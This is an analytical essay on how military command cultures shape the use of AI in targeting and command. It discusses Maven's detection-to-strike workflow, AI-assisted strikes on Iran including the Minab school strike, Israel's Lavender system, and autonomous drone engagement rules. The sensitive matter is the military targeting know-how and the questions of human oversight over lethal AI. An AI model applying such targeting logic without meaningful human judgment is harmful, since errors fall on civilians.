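| Information | Information superiority decides success in peace and war | The side with better algorithms and data thinks faster while disrupting the enemy's thinking |
| Conflict short of open war | — | AI extends war into economic, cyber and psychological pressure |
| Military power | AI changes it in kind and may make weapons 5 to 15 times as effective | AI transforms it and lets China leap ahead of the United States |
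| Asymmetry | AI offers a cheap answer to stronger opponents | — |
| Deterrence | AI can threaten nuclear forces and upset strategic stability | — |
| Sovereignty | Independence in AI is necessary for a great power | — |

Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role in command and do not usually endorse merging human and machine, whereas Chinese authors expect commanders and AI to form a "hybrid intelligence". The Chinese authors Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng predict that AI will handle routine work such as intelligence analysis until about 2030. They expect small swarms to fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s. In a distant final phase, general AI would command whole formations and design their operations.

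The comparison describes ideas without measuring how common they are, so one striking book about the distant future can shape a "core assumption" as much as a dozen cautious articles. China's leadership defines the official view of how war is changing, while Russian authors argue more openly over competing concepts. Some of the apparent unity of Chinese thought may come from this official view. Puranen and Kukkola note that military-scientific debates in Russia do not fully match what its armed forces prepare for.

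Chinese writers imagine machines commanding formations, but the PLA's public record consists mostly of experiments, prototypes and training. Russian writers are more cautious, yet Russian units already use Svod and Glaz/Groza in combat. War may have made the Russians more practical, or the Chinese may find it easier to speculate because no war has yet tested their ideas.

### One label for two armies

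A theory that classes both the Russian and Chinese armies as centralized predicts that their highest headquarters will get AI first. Nothing in either country's literature contradicts this, since writers in both want large networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons. The theory is less useful on how much authority machines should have. It is compatible with a centralized army giving them a lot or a little, so it fits both literatures but cannot explain why they differ.

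Chinese theorists are less wary than Russian ones of merging human and machine intelligence, although PLA Daily insists on a human commander. Party control makes this difference more puzzling, because sharing command with political officers might be expected to make an army more protective of human authority. The party may see software as easier to control than an ambitious general, which would fit the argument that autocrats use machines to replace people they distrust. Puranen and Kukkola suggest a reason unrelated to command structure. China is a rising power that sees AI as a chance to overtake the United States, while Russian authors tend to see it as a threat.

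"Hybrid intelligence" also has no fixed place in the chain of command, since it could serve a theater commander or a captain. Observers could learn more about Chinese command culture by seeing who can alter a plan proposed by a PLA brigade's software when the situation changes. The brigade commander might be able to alter it alone, need the commissar's agreement, or have to ask headquarters.

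## How have armies that profess mission command used AI?

The United States, Israel, Britain and Germany all claim some form of mission command. If that tradition shapes how armies use AI, their battalions and companies should have AI tools and the freedom to act on the results. American officers tend to keep tighter control than their doctrine recommends, so the Pentagon's purchases and its use of AI in war are better evidence than its manuals.

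### Maven, from the front line to the White House

When the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, intelligence analysts were working 16-hour days watching drone video. The main product is now the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user gets from a detection to a strike:

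1. AI models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
3. The user selects the target. The software finds forces that could hit it and ranks them, taking account of time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
5. The user watches the result on the same video feeds.

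Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. CSIS relies partly on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, which probably show the software at its best.

American rules of engagement determine which commander may approve a strike, and that commander can delegate the authority or keep it. Having a Maven account does not confer that authority. A captain and a four-star general can technically follow the same five steps in Maven, but the rules determine which of them may complete the fourth.

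The best evidence that Maven could move work to lower headquarters comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would let a corps, or perhaps a brigade, do the work of finding and assigning targets that once required a far larger central staff.

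The Pentagon has focused more on spreading Maven among senior headquarters. By March 2026, every American combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a global function, used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that month, the Pentagon promised to expand access quickly at regional headquarters, Bloomberg (2026) reported. Lower units are getting it too. The Pentagon is installing computers linked to Maven with forward units in the Middle East, and the Army has begun to include the system in its training and education, according to Stenson's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (2026).

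Stanley calls Maven a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the forward-deployed operator to the president. A junior commander with the same display can learn about threats that a battalion's own sensors would miss. But the president can also look at the battalion, as generals did through Predator video in the 2000s. The Marine Corps also requires its units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop. This is a small example of the upward reporting that would be expected of centralized forces based on their command culture.

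### The effort to connect every service

Maven is becoming the core of a larger effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American services and their allies. A Navy ship could then fire at a target that an Air Force drone had found for an Army brigade. The Pentagon describes the effort as interconnected capabilities rather than one system, so no single echelon sees or approves everything in it.

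The effort began in 2019. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the effort and did not track progress toward specific goals. The services were duplicating one another's work, data rules were restrictive, and few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments. Russia's Defense Ministry had similar trouble with its own unified control system, although the two militaries have opposite command traditions.

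The Pentagon has responded by centralizing the program. In the March memo, it made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, and asked for options to put it under a single office for joint all-domain command. In its 2027 budget, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes. A central office can run a network that serves captains well, which scattered offices had not produced. But whoever runs that office will also set the data formats, permissions and defaults for every captain.

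### The Army's model and the Army's program

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, describe what the Army hopes to achieve. The article is not official policy, but Kwon was then director of strategic operations at Army headquarters and so worked close to the people who make it. Their example is an infantry company in the Indo-Pacific in 2028. The commander studies data from small drones, satellites and models of the terrain, decides which ground will protect the flank, and sends a platoon there. Algorithms suggest where the platoons could best trap the enemy and which targets matter most. The platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue their own orders.

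As command culture predicts for a mission-command force, the captain gets the software and acts on its output without asking a brigade. Jensen and Kwon argue that AI will augment mission command and that soldiers may one day give a drone swarm a commander's intent, if they and the swarm's software share enough points of reference. People develop these through exercises, map problems and the study of past battles. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record these activities as data so that machines can learn from them too.

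Jensen and Kwon's proposal has two weaknesses as an account of mission command. First, a record of how thousands of officers make decisions could train software, but superiors could also use it to grade those officers, as Russia does with its drone crews. Second, Jensen and Kwon equate mission-type orders with "centralized planning, decentralized execution", a kind of formula that does not distinguish NATO's approach from Russia's, even though the captain in their own example does much of the planning. They also note that the Army is moving its focus from the brigade to the division, which puts more of the planning for complex operations one echelon higher.

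The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) program replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data that soldiers can use through many apps. The Army says in *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (2026) that the program will let every echelon from the individual soldier to the corps run AI. Two divisions have tested prototypes since September 2025. During an experiment in the California desert in July 2026, a company commander coordinated with her unit on a portable device, and Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized". *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* also reports Ellis's statement that shared data lets soldiers build new software tools themselves.

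Of all the American programs, this one comes closest to the mission-command prediction. Battalions and companies took part in the trials from early on and told the manufacturers what to change. However, the Army's announcement describes who gets the data and how much faster commanders can decide, but lists no decision that a company commander may now make without asking. Russian officials describe Svod in the same way. The Army will next give the system to the headquarters of I Corps and some of the units below it, so the rollout will start near the top. That could be because a network is easiest to set up that way, since the lower units need something to connect to.

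### GenAI.mil and the four programs compared

GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff and troops access to commercial language models. Stanley reported more than 1.2 million users in May 2026 and more than 60,000 AI agents. People use the agents for tasks such as searching federal law or getting guidance on the law of armed conflict. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts the number of users at 1.5 million within six months. Russia's Defense Ministry, by contrast, has given its language model to its central bodies.

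The American and Russian militaries differ most in their use of AI in how freely individuals can use it. An American lieutenant can put questions to a language model without going through a headquarters. Command culture would predict this difference, but so would access to technology, since American companies make many of the leading models and sell them to the Pentagon. Giving chatbots to many people also changes little if the institution stays the same. By May, about 30,000 people, or one user in 40, had been trained. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes from experience on Pentagon staffs that typical officers there do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, producing charts, papers and briefings and coordinating between offices.

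Nichols goes much further and wants units to control their own models and command AI agents as subordinates. Nichols's evidence comes largely from running agents on a home computer network as a hobby, so it shows that one officer extends the idea of mission command to software, but shows little about what the military will do.

The table compares what the four American programs do for commanders at different levels.

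| Program | Who sees the data | Who approves action | What changed for junior commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Users from forward units to the president, within the limits of their access | Whichever commander the rules of engagement authorize | They see more and report through the same system, and superiors can watch them more easily |
| Joint all-domain command | In principle, all levels of all services | Varies, because it consists of many connected systems | In principle, they can use other services' sensors and weapons |
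| Next Generation Command and Control | Soldiers up to corps headquarters | The same commanders as before; the Army has announced no change | In test units, they have combined data and AI apps on portable devices |
| GenAI.mil | The individual user | Users need no approval for a question, but still need authority to act on the answer | They can research, draft and plan with a language model of their own |

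### AI and the air campaign against Iran

Maven's largest test came in a war that had little in common with Jensen and Kwon's infantry company. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, mostly with aircraft and missiles. Staffs at large operations centers run American air campaigns. They compare possible targets, assign aircraft and missiles to them, and fit the attacks into one schedule. Central planning keeps aircraft from colliding and two units from wasting missiles on the same building. Pilots and ship crews have some freedom in how they carry out an attack, but usually little say over what to attack.

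Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used AI on a large scale, according to official statements. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that troops were using a variety of AI tools. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports Stanley's account that Maven identified the best-placed unit for each strike and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions.

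Much less is known about what the language models in Maven did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief swore in a court filing that xAI's Grok had contributed to the workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Contributed" could cover anything from proposing targets to summarizing reports. The analyst Bryan Clark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, says planners asked AI not only how to strike a given target but also which targets were worth attacking. If Clark is right, planners had begun to use the software for judgment as well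 as prediction.

The figures for speed are also hard to interpret. Stanley testified both that AI reduced targeting from "days into seconds" and that it cut the time needed to synchronize targeting across the region from weeks to hours. These must be different steps. An officer may have an hour to consider the weapons that software lists within seconds, or no time at all.

The number of strikes is not enough to tell how closely people examined each target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If a cell had 20 people on duty around the clock, like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, it would have 480 working hours, or about 29 minutes of one person's time per target. A cell ten times as large would have almost five hours per target. Central Command had also had years to prepare for a war with Iran, so its staff could have studied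 many of the targets long before, though that would help only if someone kept the files up to date.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Other counts differ, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation, so this account relies on officials who described the investigation to reporters, mostly anonymously.

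Those officials largely agree about the data. The school building had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). A September 2026 report on the Chinese news site ifeng, which relays American coverage, says commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

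Reports disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some of those staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to ifeng. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

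These accounts are compatible. People let a file go out of date, the software passed the error on, and some officers apparently relied on the software to catch it. This resembles the automation bias in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but a person can do that without knowing that there is anything to check.

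Staffing had changed as well as AI. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts. If those specialists had been in place, the same software and the same old file might have led to a different result.

A subordinate on the spot may notice that an order no longer fits, but a ship's crew firing a cruise missile at coordinates hundreds of miles away can't see a soccer field. An analyst had noted the field seven years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. More freedom for junior commanders in 2026 would not have helped them catch the mistake unless they had also had that note and the time to read it.

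At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not ensure human control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to have been *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. They could explain why fast approval is risky, but had no inside knowledge of how long officers at Central Command had spent on each target.

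Some members of Congress want to slow down target approvals. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that one bipartisan bill would, for the first five years after it passes, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. At Minab, that check would have worked only if the other source was up to date, because an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the old database would have found that they matched.

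### Gospel, Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel has gone further than the United States in letting relatively junior officers approve strikes with the help of AI. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers who spoke to journalists, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of their accounts.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military has acknowledged using it. A directorate founded in 2019 uses AI to help produce targets. In November 2023 the military described a process in which the system makes a recommendation, an intelligence analyst identifies the target separately, and the two are meant to match. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war.

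The journalist Yuval Abraham described the Lavender system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 percent accurate, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying data.

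According to Abraham's sources, an officer then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The number of people attacked by mistake can't be calculated from this figure, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and the sources do not say how the errors were distributed.

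The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's directives. That rule may exist even if officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds complying with it, so this part of the reply is compatible with the allegations. But the claim that the system makes no predictions about individuals contradicts Abraham's sources, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the software.

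At the same time, the Israeli military gave lower-ranking officers more authority over strikes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Officers at that level had never had so much freedom. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces continued to follow the law.

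The threat and the choices of senior leaders explain the timing of this delegation in Israel better than command culture does. AI helping junior and mid-ranking officers act on their own authority looks like the pattern that command culture predicts, but Israel already had that culture on October 6, when the officers did not have that authority. Its leaders granted it within hours of the worst attack in the country's history, and in November they reportedly halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk.

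The authority these officers received also differed from initiative in the usual sense. A captain who finds an unguarded river crossing uses knowledge that headquarters lacks, whereas an officer with 20 seconds to review a name on a screen adds almost nothing to the system's output. Just Security cites reports that officers often treated the software's recommendations as if they were human decisions. If so, formal authority moved down the chain of command while the judgment moved into a central system that a few intelligence specialists had built.

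### Britain and Germany before the test of war

Britain and Germany have used AI in land command far less, and neither has done so in a war of its own. British Army doctrine names mission command as the army's command philosophy. In 2025 Britain's Strategic Defence Review announced a "digital targeting web", planned to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services by 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion. In the government's example, a ship or satellite detects a threat and an aircraft, drone or cyberattack disables it.

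The British Army tested a prototype of Asgard, its contribution to the government's targeting web, in Estonia in May 2025. Asgard combines drones, digital links and AI to find targets and match them with weapons, and the army says it cuts decision times from hours to minutes. The government's announcement of the targeting web also promised faster decisions but did not mention mission command or specify which rank would make them. A separate Defence Ministry directive from November 2024 requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers who are accountable for their AI. This places responsibility near the top of each organization, but the directive does not specify how much a battalion commander may do with the technology.

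Germany has the strongest claim to the tradition, and its armed forces' leadership regulation still makes *Führen mit Auftrag*, or leading by mission, a binding principle. The German military plans an AI-assisted surveillance system, Uranos KI, for its new brigade in Lithuania, which would combine data from drones, radars and cameras to help soldiers recognize what is approaching. Giving the system to a forward brigade fits the mission-command prediction, but this brigade is close to Russia and Belarus, so it would need early warning under any command philosophy.

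Poor radio connections are a more basic obstacle for German companies. The army has spent years equipping thousands of vehicles with digital radios, but German media reported in 2025 that the new equipment had done badly in a trial with troops. A company has little use for an AI model that depends on data its radios cannot reliably carry. If German AI stays at higher headquarters for the next few years, poor connections alone could explain it.

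Britain and Germany also buy from some of the same companies as other countries. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025 for the headquarters that command its operations, where British and German officers serve. The practices they share may come partly from using the same supplier.

### Same tradition, different decisions

These forces have all distributed information more widely than one would expect from a centralized tradition. The American and British armies have built prototypes for troops as well as for headquarters, and GenAI.mil has given more than a million people access to a language model. But Russia has also given its front-line soldiers digital maps and targeting software. The mission-command forces differ from the Chinese and Russian ones in how widely they distribute information, but less clearly than the theory requires, except with language models, where American companies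 had a large head start.

The forces differ considerably in who has the authority to decide. Israel delegated the approval of dangerous strikes to mid-ranking officers. The United States ran its strikes on Iran through a regional headquarters, and its Army has announced no new authority for captains. Britain and Germany have said little about who will decide. A prediction based on their shared tradition would be the same for all four, so it cannot explain these differences.

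The kind of operation explains more. In Iran and Gaza, specialists working far away assembled long lists of targets for air attack, and AI let them do it much faster. The American military chose targets this way, but it also tested AI apps with infantry and armored companies in the California desert. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect AI to be used differently in the two settings, since it is easier to state in advance what counts as a missile base than how a company should protect its flank. The difference also matches the long-standing one between American air and ground commanders.

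The mission-command theory could still prove right about land warfare, where mission command developed, because none of these armies has yet fought a large ground war with the tools its units are now testing. The Army's new system could provide a fair test in peacetime exercises, because it can record who received each piece of information, who asked for permission and who overruled whom. If company commanders in the 4th Infantry Division act on the system's output more often without asking, and their superiors watch without intervening, the Army will have moved closer to the model that Jensen and Kwon described. If superiors use the same data mainly to correct them, Maven's single display will have encouraged close supervision from above, as helicopters did in Vietnam.

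## How much autonomy does each culture grant to machines?

Some officers and researchers regard mission command as an existing model for delegating to machines. They think a commander could give an armed robot a purpose and some limits, as he or she would a lieutenant. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), then a U.S. Air Force major studying at an Army staff college, calls mission command's seven principles a wise approach to using such weapons. *From Tools to Teammates*, a study for the Australian Army, describes a similar hope that the existing culture of mission command will be the starting point for commanding autonomous systems.

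One argument is that armies that delegate readily to people will also delegate readily to machines. The opposing argument is that centralized armies will be keener on machines because they distrust people.

### The seven principles and an evacuation robot

*Meaningful Human Command* develops the idea in the most detail. It proposes replacing "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons. That standard usually requires a trained operator with enough information and time to stop the weapon, a weapon that behaves predictably, and clear accountability for its use. But an operator can't intervene if the enemy jams the link, and constant supervision gives up much of the machine's speed. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets an intent and limits beforehand, and the machine acts within them on its own.

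The paper illustrates this with an invented story in which an uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. From three routes the vehicle offers, the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander approves once the message arrives.

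Based on this story, the paper revises ratings by the security scholar Robert Bunker, which the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA) published in 2020. The table lists both sets of ratings of whether each principle can apply to machines.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in the sense that the commander can rely on how the machine works |
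| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The story explains the concept well, but it is not evidence for the four higher ratings, because the people who wrote it also decided how well the vehicle would understand its orders. The principles have to be judged separately.

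Engineers can test a machine's competence, and Michael argues that a weapon with little human oversight needs far more testing than one with a person close by. But tests only cover the conditions that testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others.

Mission orders are the easiest principle of mission command to build into a machine. A commander can specify a task, an area, a time limit, permitted targets and the conditions for breaking off. The evacuation vehicle also repeats its orders back, as a soldier would. Michael would still rather see a soldier's face than a blinking green light when giving an order.

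**Commander's intent** is harder because it is meant for situations the order does not cover. When Bunker wrote in 2020, software could do little with a statement of purpose. Today's language models can apply one to new cases, so the higher rating is reasonable for a machine that can run such a model. But many cheap attack drones run only a small object-recognition program.

A machine can have the same map and data as its commander, but **shared understanding** also requires each to know how the other interprets them. *Meaningful Human Command* acknowledges that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, mostly with questionnaires. There is no agreed way to measure how well machines understand people, so the paper's "yes" is premature.

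Software can calculate risks, often better than a tired officer can, but **risk acceptance** also means deciding which losses are worth it, and that remains the commander's job. Michael expects robots to reduce the danger to a force's own troops, so that discussions of risk will center on escalation and civilian deaths. Those are the risks generals and politicians most want to control, so robots could give senior leaders a reason to take over decisions they now leave to junior officers.

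When the evacuation vehicle exceeds the 5 percent threshold, it appears to show disciplined initiative, much as the U.S. Army wants subordinates to do when they cannot reach their commander. But the commander had never said what to do if the report failed to arrive, and the vehicle's choice added only a few minutes. An armed drone must not cross the boundary of a hospital district just because it calculates that doing so would serve the commander's purpose. Designers therefore have to decide which limits are absolute and which may bend, so the machine's initiative becomes another list of permissions. A lieutenant can also conclude that the whole task has become pointless, or refuse an unlawful order.

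Both assessments reject the idea of mutual trust between commander and machine. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander and doesn't need to, since it has no career to lose and does not hesitate for fear of punishment. This removes half of a command culture, which includes expectations about what happens to people who decide wrongly. Those consequences fall on whoever switched the machine on. An officer who expects harsh punishment for mistakes might leave it off, or might use it and blame the software.

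All seven principles depend on accountability, though it is not one of them. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility, because people always design, approve and launch them. People will always be involved, but it may still be impossible to find one who acted unreasonably.

### An ambulance on the road

Suppose a company commander needs to keep enemy reinforcements away from a bridge until 0600. It takes one sentence to tell a lieutenant to stop enemy vehicles on the north road so that another platoon can get across. An armed drone that will have no link to its operator needs something more like this:

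- Search the road between the quarry and the crossroads until 0600.
- Attack trucks and armored vehicles heading south if the software is at least 90 percent confident of what they are.
- Do not attack anything marked with a red cross or red crescent.
- Do not attack if there are people on foot within 50 meters.
- Return if the battery falls below 20 percent or the drone loses track of its position.

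These instructions resemble the Soviet-style order for the river crossing more than the mission order. An officer from a mission-command army has to use detailed command when delegating to a simple machine. Officers trained in the Soviet tradition might find such instructions easier to write.

An ambulance drives south at 0400. If the drone detects a red cross, it does not attack. But mud may cover the marking, or the drone may be using a thermal camera, which can miss painted symbols. The software might then classify the ambulance as a truck with 93 percent confidence, and the drone would attack.

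Raising the threshold would spare more ambulances but let more enemy trucks through. Suppose that at 90 percent, the drone would attack 45 of every 50 enemy trucks and one of every five ambulances with unclear markings. At 98 percent, it would attack 30 of the trucks and none of the ambulances. Whoever chooses the threshold decides how many trucks to let through to spare an ambulance, perhaps without realizing it.

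A lieutenant could notice that the vehicle was coming from a village under shellfire, hold fire and watch it a little longer. The drone also could not meet some requirements of the law of war. For example, an ambulance can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to carry ammunition, but attackers must normally allow time to comply after giving a warning, which a drone with no link and no loudspeaker cannot give.

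People also make terrible mistakes of this kind. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026) draws on a Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment over autonomous weapons, but its title refers to just such a mistake. A capable model might recognize a muddy ambulance more reliably than an exhausted soldier. But 200 drones running the same software could all misidentify the same kind of muddy ambulance, while 200 lieutenants would probably make different mistakes.

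Investigators could ask a lieutenant what the vehicle looked like and why it seemed worth attacking. After a drone strike, they would have to question the officer who set the 90 percent threshold, the company that trained the software and the officials who approved it, and each might give a reasonable explanation.

*Meaningful Human Command* describes researcher Kate Devitt's proposal for "advance control directives", modeled on the documents in which patients specify what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would set out in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations. The directive would make it clearer who had decided what, but someone would still have to anticipate cases such as an ambulance covered in mud.

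### Experiments on trust and automation bias

How officers use these machines depends partly on how much they trust them. In Linda Skitka and colleagues' 1999 experiment on automation bias, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid and some without. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with about 97 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong recommendations. The effect is large, but the participants were students with little training and nothing at stake.

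In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether something similar happens in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

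This study is the closest anyone has come to an international comparison, but it cannot test command culture because its participants were members of the public, who have not learned the habits of their country's military headquarters. It also predates much of the public's experience with capable AI, so the share of people at each level of knowledge has probably changed considerably.

Most research on soldiers has been American. Troops in Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey generally preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, but Michael reports that those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer drones. This counts against the idea that soldiers' trust is purely personal, though people who already liked drones may have sought out more work with them.

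Paul Lushenko, a U.S. Army officer and scholar, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked American cadets about "centaur" teams, in which humans direct machines, and "minotaur" teams, in which a machine directs humans. *Meaningful Human Command* reports that the cadets were more willing to deploy with centaurs. Lushenko has also surveyed officers at American war colleges, measuring their trust in AI separately from their support for adopting it. The two can differ because an officer may want a system simply because an enemy has one.

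The cadets' preference fits mission command, in which a person sets the intent, and centralized control equally well, since few soldiers in any army are likely to want orders from a machine. No published experiment appears to have given the same task to officers from armies with different command cultures, so any claim that Russian officers trust machines more or less than American officers do is a guess.

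### What governments promise

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not specify what level is appropriate, so a person's judgment about where and when to launch a weapon may be enough.

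The directive does centralize approval. Senior Pentagon officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases.

This policy is under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed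 a defense bill that would write the phrase about human judgment into law.

*Defining Autonomy* argues that the new directive should cover software as well as munitions, because a program that chooses targets and assigns drones to them makes the lethal decision, even if each drone only follows instructions. The argument is sound, and it matters for command because an army under a munitions-only definition could strictly supervise every drone and still let a program at headquarters choose all their targets.

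The Pentagon is also gathering its autonomous forces under one organization. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it. Russia did much the same with its unmanned systems branch in 2025, so the two countries' command traditions did not lead them to organize these forces in opposite ways.

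Allied policies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies which rank must exercise the judgment or how long before an attack.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Russia has resisted new rules on these weapons at the United Nations, arguing that existing law is sufficient and emphasizing the weapons' security benefits. In December 2024, only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on the subject. The United States supported that resolution but voted against a similar one in 2025. Michael notes that American delegations had already opposed a preemptive ban for years.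 On a treaty, the American position has been closer to Russia's than to those of many NATO members.

China's position sounds stricter but covers only a narrow class of weapons. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, which it described as impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing and able to learn to do things nobody expected, among other features. *Meaningful Human Command* calls these criteria implausible. Hardly any army would want such weapons, so a ban on them would leave China free to build the ones it does want. Michael cites a 2019 statement by Mark Esper, then the U.S. defense secretary, that China was already selling drones capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. That was a rival's accusation, and a drone's capability does not establish how its buyers use it.

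Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

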